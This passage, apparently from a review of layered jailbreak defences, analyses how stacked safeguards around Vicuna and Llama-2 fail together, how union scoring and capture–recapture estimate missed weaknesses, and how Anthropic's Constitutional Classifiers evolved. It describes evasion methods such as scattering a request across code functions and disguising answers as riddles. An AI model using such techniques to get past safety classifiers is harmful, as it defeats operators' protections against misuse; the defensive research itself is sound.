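These three figures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone attacks a likelihood filter and a guard model separately and gets the same 8 of 10 requests past each, so the first figure is 80%. The prompts that got past the guard model are odd enough for the filter to flag, and those that got past the filter are too blunt to get past the guard model. No prompt gets past both, so the second figure is 0%. The attacker then works on both defences at once and, for 5 of the 10 requests, finds prompts fluent and indirect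 enough to get past both, so the third figure is 50%. With a different pair of defences, the first two figures could still be 80% and 0%, while the third could be 0% or 80%.

The formula for the joint miss rate applies only to the second quantity, and only to the prompts in the test. An attacker who faces the whole stack will write different prompts, much as He et al. aimed a single search at three image detectors together. Testing the layers separately also misses any effect one layer has on the next. An operator therefore has to attack the assembled stack to learn how much gets through.

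Other studies have found large differences between fixed and adaptive tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences one at a time with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The majority of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), the attack success rate against a pipeline of input and output classifiers rose from 0% to 71% once the attack took account of the pipeline's parts.

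### Two attacks on an undefended model already agree

Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked each safeguard separately and checked whether the same requests got past both safeguards in each pair. Among the fifteen pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On their own, these figures suggest that the safeguards share serious weaknesses.

The control was to attack Vicuna three times with no safeguard and correlate the results. The three correlations were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, averaging 0.62. With no safeguards present, this correlation had to come from the attack, the model and the requests. The correlation between two safeguards would have to be clearly higher than this to show that pairing them created a shared weakness.

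No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above the control's. Five pairs were above 0.62 and ten were below. The two probes had the highest correlation, but it exceeded the control by only 0.026, while the control's own three values differed by up to 0.094. Correlations of 0.5 or 0.6 are high, so the safeguards' failures were far from independent. But the correlations between safeguards were about as high as the attack's correlation with itself, so the experiment gives no reason to blame any particular combination of mechanisms.

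After two runs of the control, no pair was above its average. The third run lowered that average and left five pairs slightly above it, so stopping at two runs would have made the result look cleaner than the evidence justified.

The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11, and no higher correlation was possible because the guard model let so few attacks through. The low correlations therefore don't show that the other safeguards complemented it well. When one safeguard fails on 3% of requests and the other on 72%, as the guard model and the likelihood filter did, the maximum φ is about 0.11. That pair's measured correlation was also 0.11, so the few requests that got past the guard model also got past the filter.

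Yang observed that his language-model judges had correlations similar to those in the first version of the study. The similarity only weakly supports either result, because his judges all read the same actions, whereas each safeguard on Vicuna faced prompts written to defeat it.

### Some requests are easier than others

If the safeguards don't share a weakness, the most likely reason they fail on the same requests is that Vicuna gives harmful help with some requests much more readily than with others.

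Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded with no safeguard. After they allowed for difficulty, the average correlation between two safeguards' failures fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171, across the fifteen pairs that exclude the guard model. They also fitted a statistical model in which difficulty was the only thing the safeguards had in common. It predicted an average correlation of 0.487, which is 83% of the measured 0.585.

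Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for software, but in their model some inputs are hard for the programs themselves. Here the difficulty comes mostly from the protected model and the request, because five of the seven safeguards barely affected the attack. Replacing one of those five with a different weak detector would probably have left the same requests exposed.

The two probes kept the highest correlation after the adjustment, at 0.27. They read the same model and were trained on the same examples, so they might be expected to share a weakness. But the early-layer probe was mostly detecting topics. It could tell two collections of harmless prompts apart 87% of the time, but scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one from the same benchmark only 64% of the time. Some of the correlation may therefore have had little to do with recognising harm.

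Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected a different explanation, that all seven safeguards depend on the same model, whose safety training is shallow. Their results are consistent with this explanation but can also be explained without it. A direct test would have to change the protected model's safety training while keeping the safeguards the same.

### The same prompts through every safeguard

For the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from all eight searches, one for each safeguard and one for the undefended model. They sent all 800 prompts through every safeguard and through the undefended model.

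The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because both passed all 800 prompts to Vicuna and returned its answers unchanged. The correlation is therefore not evidence that a text filter and a probe of internal activations miss all the same attacks. The researchers spotted the problem because each defense also had a correlation of 1 with the undefended model.

The token-anomaly filter blocked 7 of the 800 prompts, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786. SmoothLLM does not make blocking decisions, but with it in place, the share of prompts that produced harmful help fell from 73.5% to 57%.

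The correlations between safeguards mostly measured whether the safeguards did anything. A safeguard's correlation with the undefended model shows how much it changes the outcome, and these values alone predicted the correlation between two safeguards to within 0.04 for 18 of the 21 pairs. In the other three pairs, both safeguards altered what the model generated or blocked most prompts, and the predictions were off by at most 0.055.

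The thresholds are part of the reason, because the adjustable detectors were allowed to block only 1% of ordinary instructions, and at that setting four of them let nearly every adapted prompt through. Researchers should run the same prompts through the model with no detector before drawing conclusions from a high correlation between two detectors.

These figures come from only one of the three runs because every safeguard had to process the prompts from every search. Unlike the figures for separate attacks, they have no repeated control.

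### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the stack as a whole, and did the same for a version without the guard model and for four pairs. The prediction in this table is the share of requests that got past every member in separate attacks:

| Stack | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
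| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and SmoothLLM | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The full stack let through 7 of 300 attacks and the guard model alone let through 9, a difference that could easily be chance. Any benefit from the other six safeguards was too small to detect with this many attempts, but the study doesn't show that they add nothing to the guard model. Researchers would need about 1,500 attempts against each system to detect reliably that extra layers had halved a 3% success rate.

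Without the guard model, the other six layers had more room to help. Together they let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for SmoothLLM, the best of the six on its own. The gain looks real, but the six-layer stack was still far worse than the guard model alone.

None of the four pairs let through fewer attacks than its stronger member. By contrast, Luo and Han (2026) found in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that a pair of output guards cut attack success by 83.7%, compared with 70.8% for the better guard alone, but their attacks were not adapted to the defences. Their two guards also each worked well on their own, while every pair in the Vicuna experiment contained at least one safeguard that barely affected the attack. The Vicuna experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether two good detectors would complement each other.

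In every stack without the guard model, more attacks got through than the separate tests predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between layers, but for the pairs, chance variation between attack runs is enough to explain it. Two runs against the undefended model each succeed on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so the formula for the joint miss rate gives 67% for requests on which both succeed. Treating the two runs as tests of two safeguards would therefore predict that 67% of attacks get through a stack of both. The actual rate would be 74%, because neither safeguard exists. The gap is 7 percentage points, and for the real pairs it was between 7 and 9.

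The six-layer prediction has the same problem, but worse, because it counts a request only if six separate searches all succeed. Even a safeguard that does nothing can lower the predicted success rate if its search fails by chance on some requests. The result is still a good reason not to estimate a stack's security from separate attacks, but it doesn't show that the layers made each other less effective.

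Direct attacks can also make a stack look safer than it is, because the search may be too weak to find prompts that get past the defences. In the first version of the study, the attack on the six-layer stack found no prompt that worked for any of the 100 requests, although separate tests had predicted 19% success. In the current version, the corresponding stack let through 57%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the versions used different thresholds, among other changes.

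### How layers create new refusals

JailbreakBench also includes 100 harmless prompts on the same subjects as the harmful ones. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one safeguard, or the model running with it, refused 60 of these prompts. If the refusals had been independent, the total would have been about 81. The safeguards therefore tended to refuse the same harmless prompts, which normally helps under a veto rule.

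The assembled stack refused 83 of the 100 prompts. These were all 60 that at least one safeguard had refused on its own, plus 23 that none had. The result was the same in all three runs.

Two of the layers caused this by changing the prompt rather than only approving or blocking it. The refusal prompt adds text that makes the model more likely to refuse. SmoothLLM has the model answer altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority. When both are active, the model receives damaged copies of a harmless question along with the text that encourages refusal. It may then refuse most of the copies, even though it would have answered the question with either layer alone. The probes, meanwhile, read activations that the other layers have changed.

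Removing the guard model barely reduced refusals of harmless prompts, since the other six safeguards still refused 82 of them. The guard model alone refused 26, including the 8 that Vicuna refused without any safeguard. Adding the other six to the guard model would raise the refusal rate on these prompts from 26% to 83%, with no detectable security benefit in the study.

Results were worse on 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The full stack refused 398 of them (99.5%), while the guard model alone refused 35%. The predicted rate for the full stack, based on separate tests of the seven safeguards, was 90%. Both collections are harder than everyday traffic, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, but the study reports no refusal rate for the full stack in ordinary use.

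Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, found similar interactions among defences against prompt injection in AI agents that use software tools. An agent completed 32 of 40 harmless tasks with no defences, but only 2 with a particular stack of four. Of the 38 failures, 30 appeared only when defences interacted, 6 matched a failure that one defence caused alone, and 2 were unclear.

In one example, an agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. The first defence added markers to outside text, marking it as untrusted. The second removed anything that looked like a command, but ignored text shorter than eight characters. The title has seven, so the second defence would normally have ignored it. But the markers made it 23 characters long, so the second defence deleted "Help" as an instruction, and the agent wrote only "me". Reversing the order fixed the problem.

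Better engineering can recover some of the usefulness that such stacks lose. When Chen and colleagues changed the four-layer stack to preserve information about where cleaned text had come from, the agent completed 35% of the harmless tasks, up from 5%, and the stack still stopped all the fixed attacks. Even so, the extra layers were hard to justify. With a two-layer stack, the agent completed 77.5% of harmless tasks, and when the researchers designed attacks for each whole stack, 8% succeeded against both the two-layer stack and the original four-layer one.

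An operator can avoid this problem by choosing detectors that only read a prompt or response and return a verdict. A stack of such detectors blocks a harmless prompt only if at least one of them would block it alone.

### What held up on Llama-2

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, another open model from 2023, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna. Without a safeguard, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, which left too few successes for several of the comparisons.

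The control was too unstable to use. The three correlations between runs against the undefended model were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, so they could not show whether any pair of safeguards was more strongly correlated than the control. The guard model let through so few attacks that its results varied unpredictably between runs. None of the 300 attacks on the full stack succeeded, but only 1.3% had succeeded against the guard model alone. Llama-2 refused every matched harmless prompt with all seven safeguards, but it had refused half of them with no safeguards, so the test of false refusals also failed.

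Three comparisons still gave usable results. Difficulty again explained part of the correlation between safeguards, but 34% of it rather than 71%. This may be because luck plays a larger part in which requests get through when a model resists most attacks. The 71% figure is therefore specific to Vicuna and this attack.

Without the guard model, the stack let through 6.3% of attacks, again more than the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests. The refusal prompt alone let through 5.3%, so adding the other five layers did not measurably improve on it.

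The third comparison sent the same 800 prompts through every safeguard. It was more informative on Llama-2 than on Vicuna because more of the safeguards acted. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 prompts but prevented few harmful answers, since Llama-2 would have refused most of those prompts anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 but stopped more prompts that would have succeeded, so the number of prompts blocked was a poor guide to which of the two was more useful.

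The strangest result was that the attack succeeded more often against Llama-2 with SmoothLLM (50%) than without it (15%). Most of the difference arose because the search against SmoothLLM happened to find better prompts, which succeeded 42% of the time even on the undefended model. The 15% figure therefore underestimates how vulnerable the undefended model was. The same prompts succeeded 53% of the time with SmoothLLM, but the difference between 42% and 53% could be chance. On Vicuna, SmoothLLM had clearly reduced the success of identical prompts.

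Both models have about 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current commercial systems. Each attack was a single message, so the results may not apply to attackers who build up to a request over a long conversation, split it across accounts or plant instructions in material that an agent reads. All the requests came from one benchmark.

The method also becomes less informative as safeguards improve. Researchers can't measure whether two detectors fail together if one of them almost never fails, as was the case for the guard model even on Vicuna. Larger test sets would help, as would stronger attacks that sometimes get past the best detectors. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe measuring shared failures among effective safeguards as an open problem.

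## Red-team studies: what several attack methods find together

Testers can also combine attacks. If two attacks succeed on different requests, someone who tries both will get harmful responses to more requests than someone who uses only the better one. A detector's measured strength therefore depends partly on which attacks the testers tried.

### Scoring by the union of attacks

Under union scoring, a request counts as defended only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on requests 1 to 30 out of 100 and another on requests 21 to 40. Their success rates are 30% and 20%, but an attacker who has both can succeed on requests 1 to 40, so the union score is 40%.

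The historical precedent is AutoAttack, a test for image classifiers. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it, combining two improved versions of a standard attack with two existing attacks that complemented them. None of the four needs tuning, which matters because badly tuned attacks had often made defences look stronger than they were. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from recent papers. For all but one, accuracy on attacked images was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%.

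Language models have no equally settled standard. Luo and Han list three current ways of scoring attacks: the average over all attempts, success on any of several attempts, and success with any of several variants of an attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) write in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that many papers still report an attack at only one or a few settings. They want the minimum standard to include the union of successes across settings.

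Researchers tested two attacks on 100 harmful requests. In one, a language model repeatedly revises its prompt based on the protected model's replies. The other teaches the protected model an invented code and sends the request in that code.

| Attack and protected model | Settings tried | Average setting | Best setting | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised prompts, Mistral-7B | 9 | 40% | 69% | 88% |
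| Revised prompts, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 52% | 75% | 93% |
| Invented code, Mistral-7B | 36 | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Invented code, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Invented code, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 3% | 17% | 43% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, 57 of the 100 requests were safe from the invented code in all 36 settings tested, though other settings might break some of them. A developer who saw only the most effective attack setting would have counted 83 as safe.

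Testing this thoroughly takes a lot of computing time. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) combined six attack methods and tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests on 33 open models. This took an average of 29 minutes per request on a data-centre processor, or about 144 hours per model. The paper also ranked the models by sending the 300 requests without any disguise, which takes very little computing time. Across model families, this ranking closely matched the ranking by union score (a rank correlation of 0.94), although most models answered fewer than 5% of the plain requests.

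Ranking detectors by how well they block plain harmful requests would be risky. The middle-layer probe on Vicuna blocked most of those requests but none of the adapted ones.

### Different methods or just more attempts

A union score can also rise just because the attacker tries again. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. The control runs on undefended Vicuna show the same effect. Each succeeded on about 74% of requests, but any two together would cover about 81%. Before crediting diversity for the gain from a second attack, researchers should therefore check how much a second run of the first attack would have gained.

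The figures from Maple and colleagues allow a rough check of this kind, because their prompt-revising attack came with three templates, each built on a different style of persuasion. An attacker who can send three prompts per request could try each template once, or choose one template and revise the prompt twice:

| Three prompts per request | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt from each template | 48% | 66% |
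| Three prompts from an average template | 59% | 67% |
| Three prompts from the best template | 69% | 75% |

With so few prompts, sticking with one template worked at least as well as trying all three. Reaching the union of 88% on Mistral-7B required running every template to its full length. Some of the gap between the best setting and the union therefore comes from the union's larger budget, which a determined attacker may well have.

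Union scoring also makes errors in judging responses more serious. Deciding whether a model's answer is really harmful help is harder than recognising a misclassified image, and the false positives of a human or automated judge add up over attempts, just as false alarms add up under a veto rule. If a judge wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless responses as harmful, independently each time, a request that never yields harmful help still has a 52% chance of at least one false success in 727 attempts. Beyer and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring two classifiers to agree that a response was harmful.

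The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each. When they counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, all 50 requests succeeded. When a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were, only 25 did. For attacks that translate the request into a less common language, the two methods gave success rates of 96% and 2.7%. Many of the apparent successes on Vicuna were translations of the request back into English.

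Even the ranking of attacks depended on the number of attempts. On Vicuna, an attack that rephrases the request beat one that sets it in a fictional scene by 32 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed each attack up to five responses, which also meant cutting the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one. Under those conditions, the rephrasing attack trailed by 50 points. A union score should therefore be reported with the number of attempts and the method of judging them.

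### Two attacks on the same guard model

The experiment on seven safeguards around Vicuna shows that testing with only one attack can be very misleading. One attack, a program that recombines ready-made sentences around the harmful request, succeeded on only 3% of attempts against the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried an attacker language model that reads each reply and rewrites its own prompt. It tested a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with the program's 720.

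Each figure below is a share of 300 attempts. The last column is calculated from the counts of attempts on which one or both methods succeeded.

| Safeguard | Recombining program | Attacker model | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 76% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 76% |
| SmoothLLM | 65% | 19% | 69% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 21% |

Of 300 attempts against the guard model, 55 succeeded only with the attacker model, 6 only with the program, and 3 with both, for a total of 64. A developer who tested with just the program would have found 9 of those 64 failures and concluded that the guard model stops 97% of attacks.

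Testing with the attacker model alone would have misled in a different way. It would have found 58 of the 64 failures but made the guard model look almost useless, because the guard model lowered the attacker model's success rate only from 22% to 19%. The refusal prompt would have looked like the best safeguard, although it did nothing against the program. By union score, the guard model is clearly the strongest of the seven safeguards, but it lets through about seven times as many attacks as testing with the program alone would have suggested.

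The difference in budget can explain why the attacker model did worse than the program against the other safeguards, but not why it did better against the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard model flags the program's framing sentences as a jailbreak, whereas the attacker model rewrites the request itself to look harmless.

A red team that chose its methods by average success would have dropped the attacker model. Almost all of the model's value came from the one safeguard that the program couldn't beat. Against the other six, the model added only 2 to 13 successes to the roughly 200 that the program had already achieved. Similarly, the solver Sol ranked low but contributed the most to its portfolio.

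The attacker model would also better test whether the other six safeguards add anything to the guard model, because 58 of its attacks got past the guard model, compared with 9 of the program's. The refusal prompt might help, since it cut the attacker model's success rate from 22% to 7%, but it also caused many false refusals.

### Noticing an attack that nobody has catalogued

No red team has every method, so an operator may also want to know when an unfamiliar one arrives. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built a monitor that examines a stream of attack prompts instead of judging each prompt separately. It works as follows:

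1. For each known attack method, the developer records the protected model's activations on sample prompts.
2. The monitor measures how unusual each new prompt would be for each known method.
3. It averages these measurements over the last ten prompts and picks the known method that fits them best.
4. If even that method fits badly three times in a row, the monitor raises an alarm, and the operator sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review.

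Qian and colleagues held out each of eleven attack methods in turn and treated it as new. The monitor detected the new method in 46% of streams, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected it in 65%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams that came from a single known method.

The farther a new method was from its nearest known one, the more often the monitor noticed it, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods. An attack unlike most known attacks can still go unnoticed if it closely resembles one of them. Part of this correlation is built in, because Qian and colleagues calculated distance from the same scores that trigger the alarm. Measuring distance also requires sample prompts from the new method, so an operator can't use it to predict which unknown attacks will go unnoticed.

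They then added the monitor to two existing detectors, MTK and Prompt Guard 2, without changing either. The test replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2, including 1,729 that had originally succeeded:

| Detector | Successful attacks stopped alone | With the ten-prompt monitor | With the whole-stream monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

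The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points are useful but uncertain, and the smallest could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 13 points. The gains also depend on the assumption that stricter review always stops the harmful answer. The monitors escalated another 8% to 16% of prompts in these streams, and every 100 extra escalations stopped only 5 to 8 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The monitor could raise more false alarms in ordinary use because it is designed for a stream of attacks. A harmless conversation doesn't match any known attack method either, so the monitor might flag it too. An operator would have to run the monitor only on prompts that already look suspicious, or train it to recognize harmless traffic, and then measure the false alarms again.

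### Estimating what every tester missed

A union score counts only the failures that someone found. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) proposed estimating the rest in security testing with capture–recapture, a method from biology. To count the frogs in a pond, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If a tenth of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the frogs.

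The same reasoning works for two red-teamers who search a system separately. Suppose Ann finds 20 weaknesses, Ben finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. Ann found 6 of Ben's 15, or 40%. If she found 40% of all weaknesses, there are 20 / 0.4 = 50 in total. Together they found 29, so about 21 remain. In general:

estimated total = (Ann's finds × Ben's finds) / finds in common

This estimate assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that Ann's finds are independent of Ben's. Suppose there are 100 weaknesses, 40 obvious and 60 obscure. Ann and Ben think alike, so each finds a random half of the obvious ones and none of the obscure ones. Each has 20, and they share about 10, so the estimate is about 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. They have found about 30 between them and believe that about 10 remain, when about 70 do.

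The cause is covariance, as with detectors that miss the same cases. The formula assumes that the covariance of Ann's and Ben's finds is zero. If Ann finds a share a of all weaknesses and Ben finds a share b, on average it gives roughly this fraction of the true total:

ab / (ab + covariance)

In the example, ab is 0.04 and the covariance is 0.06, which gives 40%. Any positive covariance makes the estimate too low. If the testers deliberately look in different places, the covariance may be negative and the estimate too high.

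Another difficulty is that the two attacks on the guard model shared too few successes for a reliable estimate. The program succeeded 9 times and the attacker model 58 times, with 3 successes in common. From these counts, the formula gives an estimate that attacks like these could succeed on 174 of the 300 attempts. A correction that Geer recommends for small samples lowers this to about 147. Both figures are far above the 64 actually found, but even if all 300 were vulnerable, chance alone would produce about 2 shared successes, which is hardly different from 3. A reliable estimate needs many more shared successes, which are rare against a good guard model.

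Software engineers have used capture–recapture since at least 1993 to estimate how many design faults reviewers missed. There seems to be no published estimate of this kind for jailbreak red-teaming, but a few projects from 2026 come close. The most thorough, Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), estimates how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from all of its logs. The test system kept a complete hidden record, so Theodoro could check the estimates against it.

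Two of the logs lost records in the same outages. Estimates from those two alone were on average 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Their 95% confidence intervals were typically about 4 actions wide and contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, after Theodoro excluded 23 others because of technical faults. Adding a different kind of evidence, the final state of the files and records the agent had worked on, raised the 10 to 269. For red-teaming, this suggests that a third tester who works like the first two would help much less than one who works differently.

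Theodoro also describes two related projects. One estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is, treating each angle of the audit as a separate catch. The other used several language-model judges to estimate how many labels in a dataset were wrong. Its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

Recruiting testers by type of attack is one way to find testers who differ. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2026) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. Attacks from different families may still succeed on the same easy requests, as the attacks on Vicuna did. Geer repeats the 1993 study's advice to group faults that are about equally hard to find and make a separate estimate for each group. This requires every group to include some faults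 that more than one reviewer found.

Organisers also have to record repeated finds. A bounty programme, such as Anthropic's for jailbreaks, can't be used to measure the overlap if it keeps only the first report of each weakness. Nobody can find a weakness twice if developers fix it as soon as someone reports it, but for that case Geer describes an estimate based on how quickly the finds decline. If one week of testing finds 40 weaknesses and an equally intense second week finds 30 new ones, testers seem to find a quarter of the remaining weaknesses each week, which implies 160 at the start. This estimate is also likely to be too low, because testers find the easy weaknesses first.

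Another approach counts the types of case that have appeared only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies it to gaps in the testing of machine-learning systems. Suppose a red team sorts 200 successful jailbreaks into types, and 12 of the types appear just once. The Good–Turing formula then gives a chance of about 12/200, or 6%, that the next success will be of a new type. This estimate holds only if the next attacker draws from the same mix of methods as the red team, which an adaptive attacker has no reason to do.

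## Deployed systems: classifiers in production and outside tests

Companies that sell access to their models have to stop misuse without refusing many harmless requests or spending much on extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes in detail how Anthropic changed its safeguards under these pressures. Anthropic first replaced two classifiers with one, then combined that one with a probe, so the paper contains evidence both for a single strong classifier and for combining detectors.

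### One classifier that reads the whole exchange

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, screened prompts and responses separately. The company trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not help with. According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a subject.

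Further testing revealed two ways past the pair of classifiers. The first splits a request into pieces, for example across several functions in a long program that each return a word or two. The prompt tells the model to assemble the words and to answer with brackets between the letters, so the prompt classifier receives what looks like ordinary code and the response classifier receives scrambled text. The second disguises the answer. In Anthropic's example, the prompt is a riddle about how to make "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the model explains how to make hydrochloric acid in the same terms.

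Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise but only to 49% under another. Anthropic expects attackers to find others that reduce accuracy less.

An exchange classifier reads the prompt, then checks the response in batches as the model writes it, with the prompt still in view. If the prompt is a riddle, its clues reveal what the answer means. If the prompt scatters a request in pieces, the request often becomes recognisable once the model starts putting it back together. A better way of combining verdicts from the older pair of separate prompt and response classifiers would not have helped much, because both can label such an attack harmless.

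Anthropic paid people to attack both systems using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the pair in 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries, which is about half the rate. Four attacks on the pair got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

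The exchange classifier outperformed the pair without refusing more queries. Anthropic set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries and the pair refused 0.073%.

The counts are small, though. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would be in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, with the pair on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier on Opus 4. Anthropic thinks the difference in models mattered little because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

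A bigger complication is that the two classifiers differ in size. The exchange classifier is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, while the older system used a smaller model to classify responses, which is why the new system needed 50% more compute. Some of the improvement may have come from the larger model, and Anthropic doesn't report testing a response classifier of the same size. Anthropic also suggests that the two kinds of classifier could complement each other, but it chose the simpler design.

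### Adding a probe

Anthropic turned to probes to reduce computing costs. Its probe scores each token (a word or word fragment) using the activations from every layer of the protected model. The probe is hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with a long harmless passage, and an ordinary training method would push the probe to score that passage as suspicious.

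Anthropic averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a flag. It also made training depend mostly on the passages that the probe scored as most harmful, so the probe was not penalized for scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. Removing either change, or having the probe read fewer layers, let more attacks through.

Anthropic estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token.

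Anthropic compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work it had not used for training. It again set each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone. The probe beat a small external classifier and almost matched another about three times that size, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. On these exchanges, averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the two external classifiers' scores helped less.

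This is better evidence for combining detectors than most benchmark studies, because every system had the same false-alarm rate on the same conversations and the extra detector needed almost no additional computation. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so a service used mainly by chemists might benefit less from adding it. The attacks were also fixed in advance. If the red-teamers had developed them against external classifiers, the collection would contain many prompts that are hard for those classifiers to detect, which would favour the probe.

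Anthropic attributes the gain to the lower rank correlation between the probe's scores and the Haiku classifier's. Rank correlation measures how similarly two detectors order the attacks. Unlike φ, it doesn't measure how many attacks both detectors miss at their chosen thresholds.

### The production system

In the final design, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system uses a weighted sum of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier) to determine whether to block it. Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic, from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of queries, and the system flagged about 0.05%. The second stage cleared about 99% of the queries it received, but it can't catch anything the probe misses.

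The system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. An updated classifier and software optimisations, which are unrelated to combining detectors, account for a threefold reduction. Most of the rest came from the probe. An earlier two-stage system ran a small external classifier on everything, which took up 77% of its computation. Replacing that classifier with a probe removed nearly all of that computation and roughly halved the traffic passed on, which is enough to explain the eightfold saving over the two-stage system.

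| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions in enough detail. At the rate per query seen with the original pair, they would have found three or four vulnerabilities, so finding one is encouraging but not conclusive. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards since testing the first two systems. It gave the later attackers sample questions and marking criteria,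 which should have made their job easier.

The three systems that read the whole exchange had similar vulnerability rates, and chance could easily explain the differences. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the original pair's rate. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, a gap that large in their favour would occur about one time in 20, so the live attacks moderately support reading the whole exchange. The live attacks are also consistent with the probe saving a great deal of computation without weakening the system, but the evidence that it strengthens the system comes from the fixed attacks.

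A clean record in a bounty programme doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks. No participant in the two-stage system's programme found an attack that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic doesn't report the results of a comparable expert effort against the final system. The two systems are easy to confuse because the abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the ICLR conference website calls the two-stage version "production-grade".

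### Four companies' models under the same attacks

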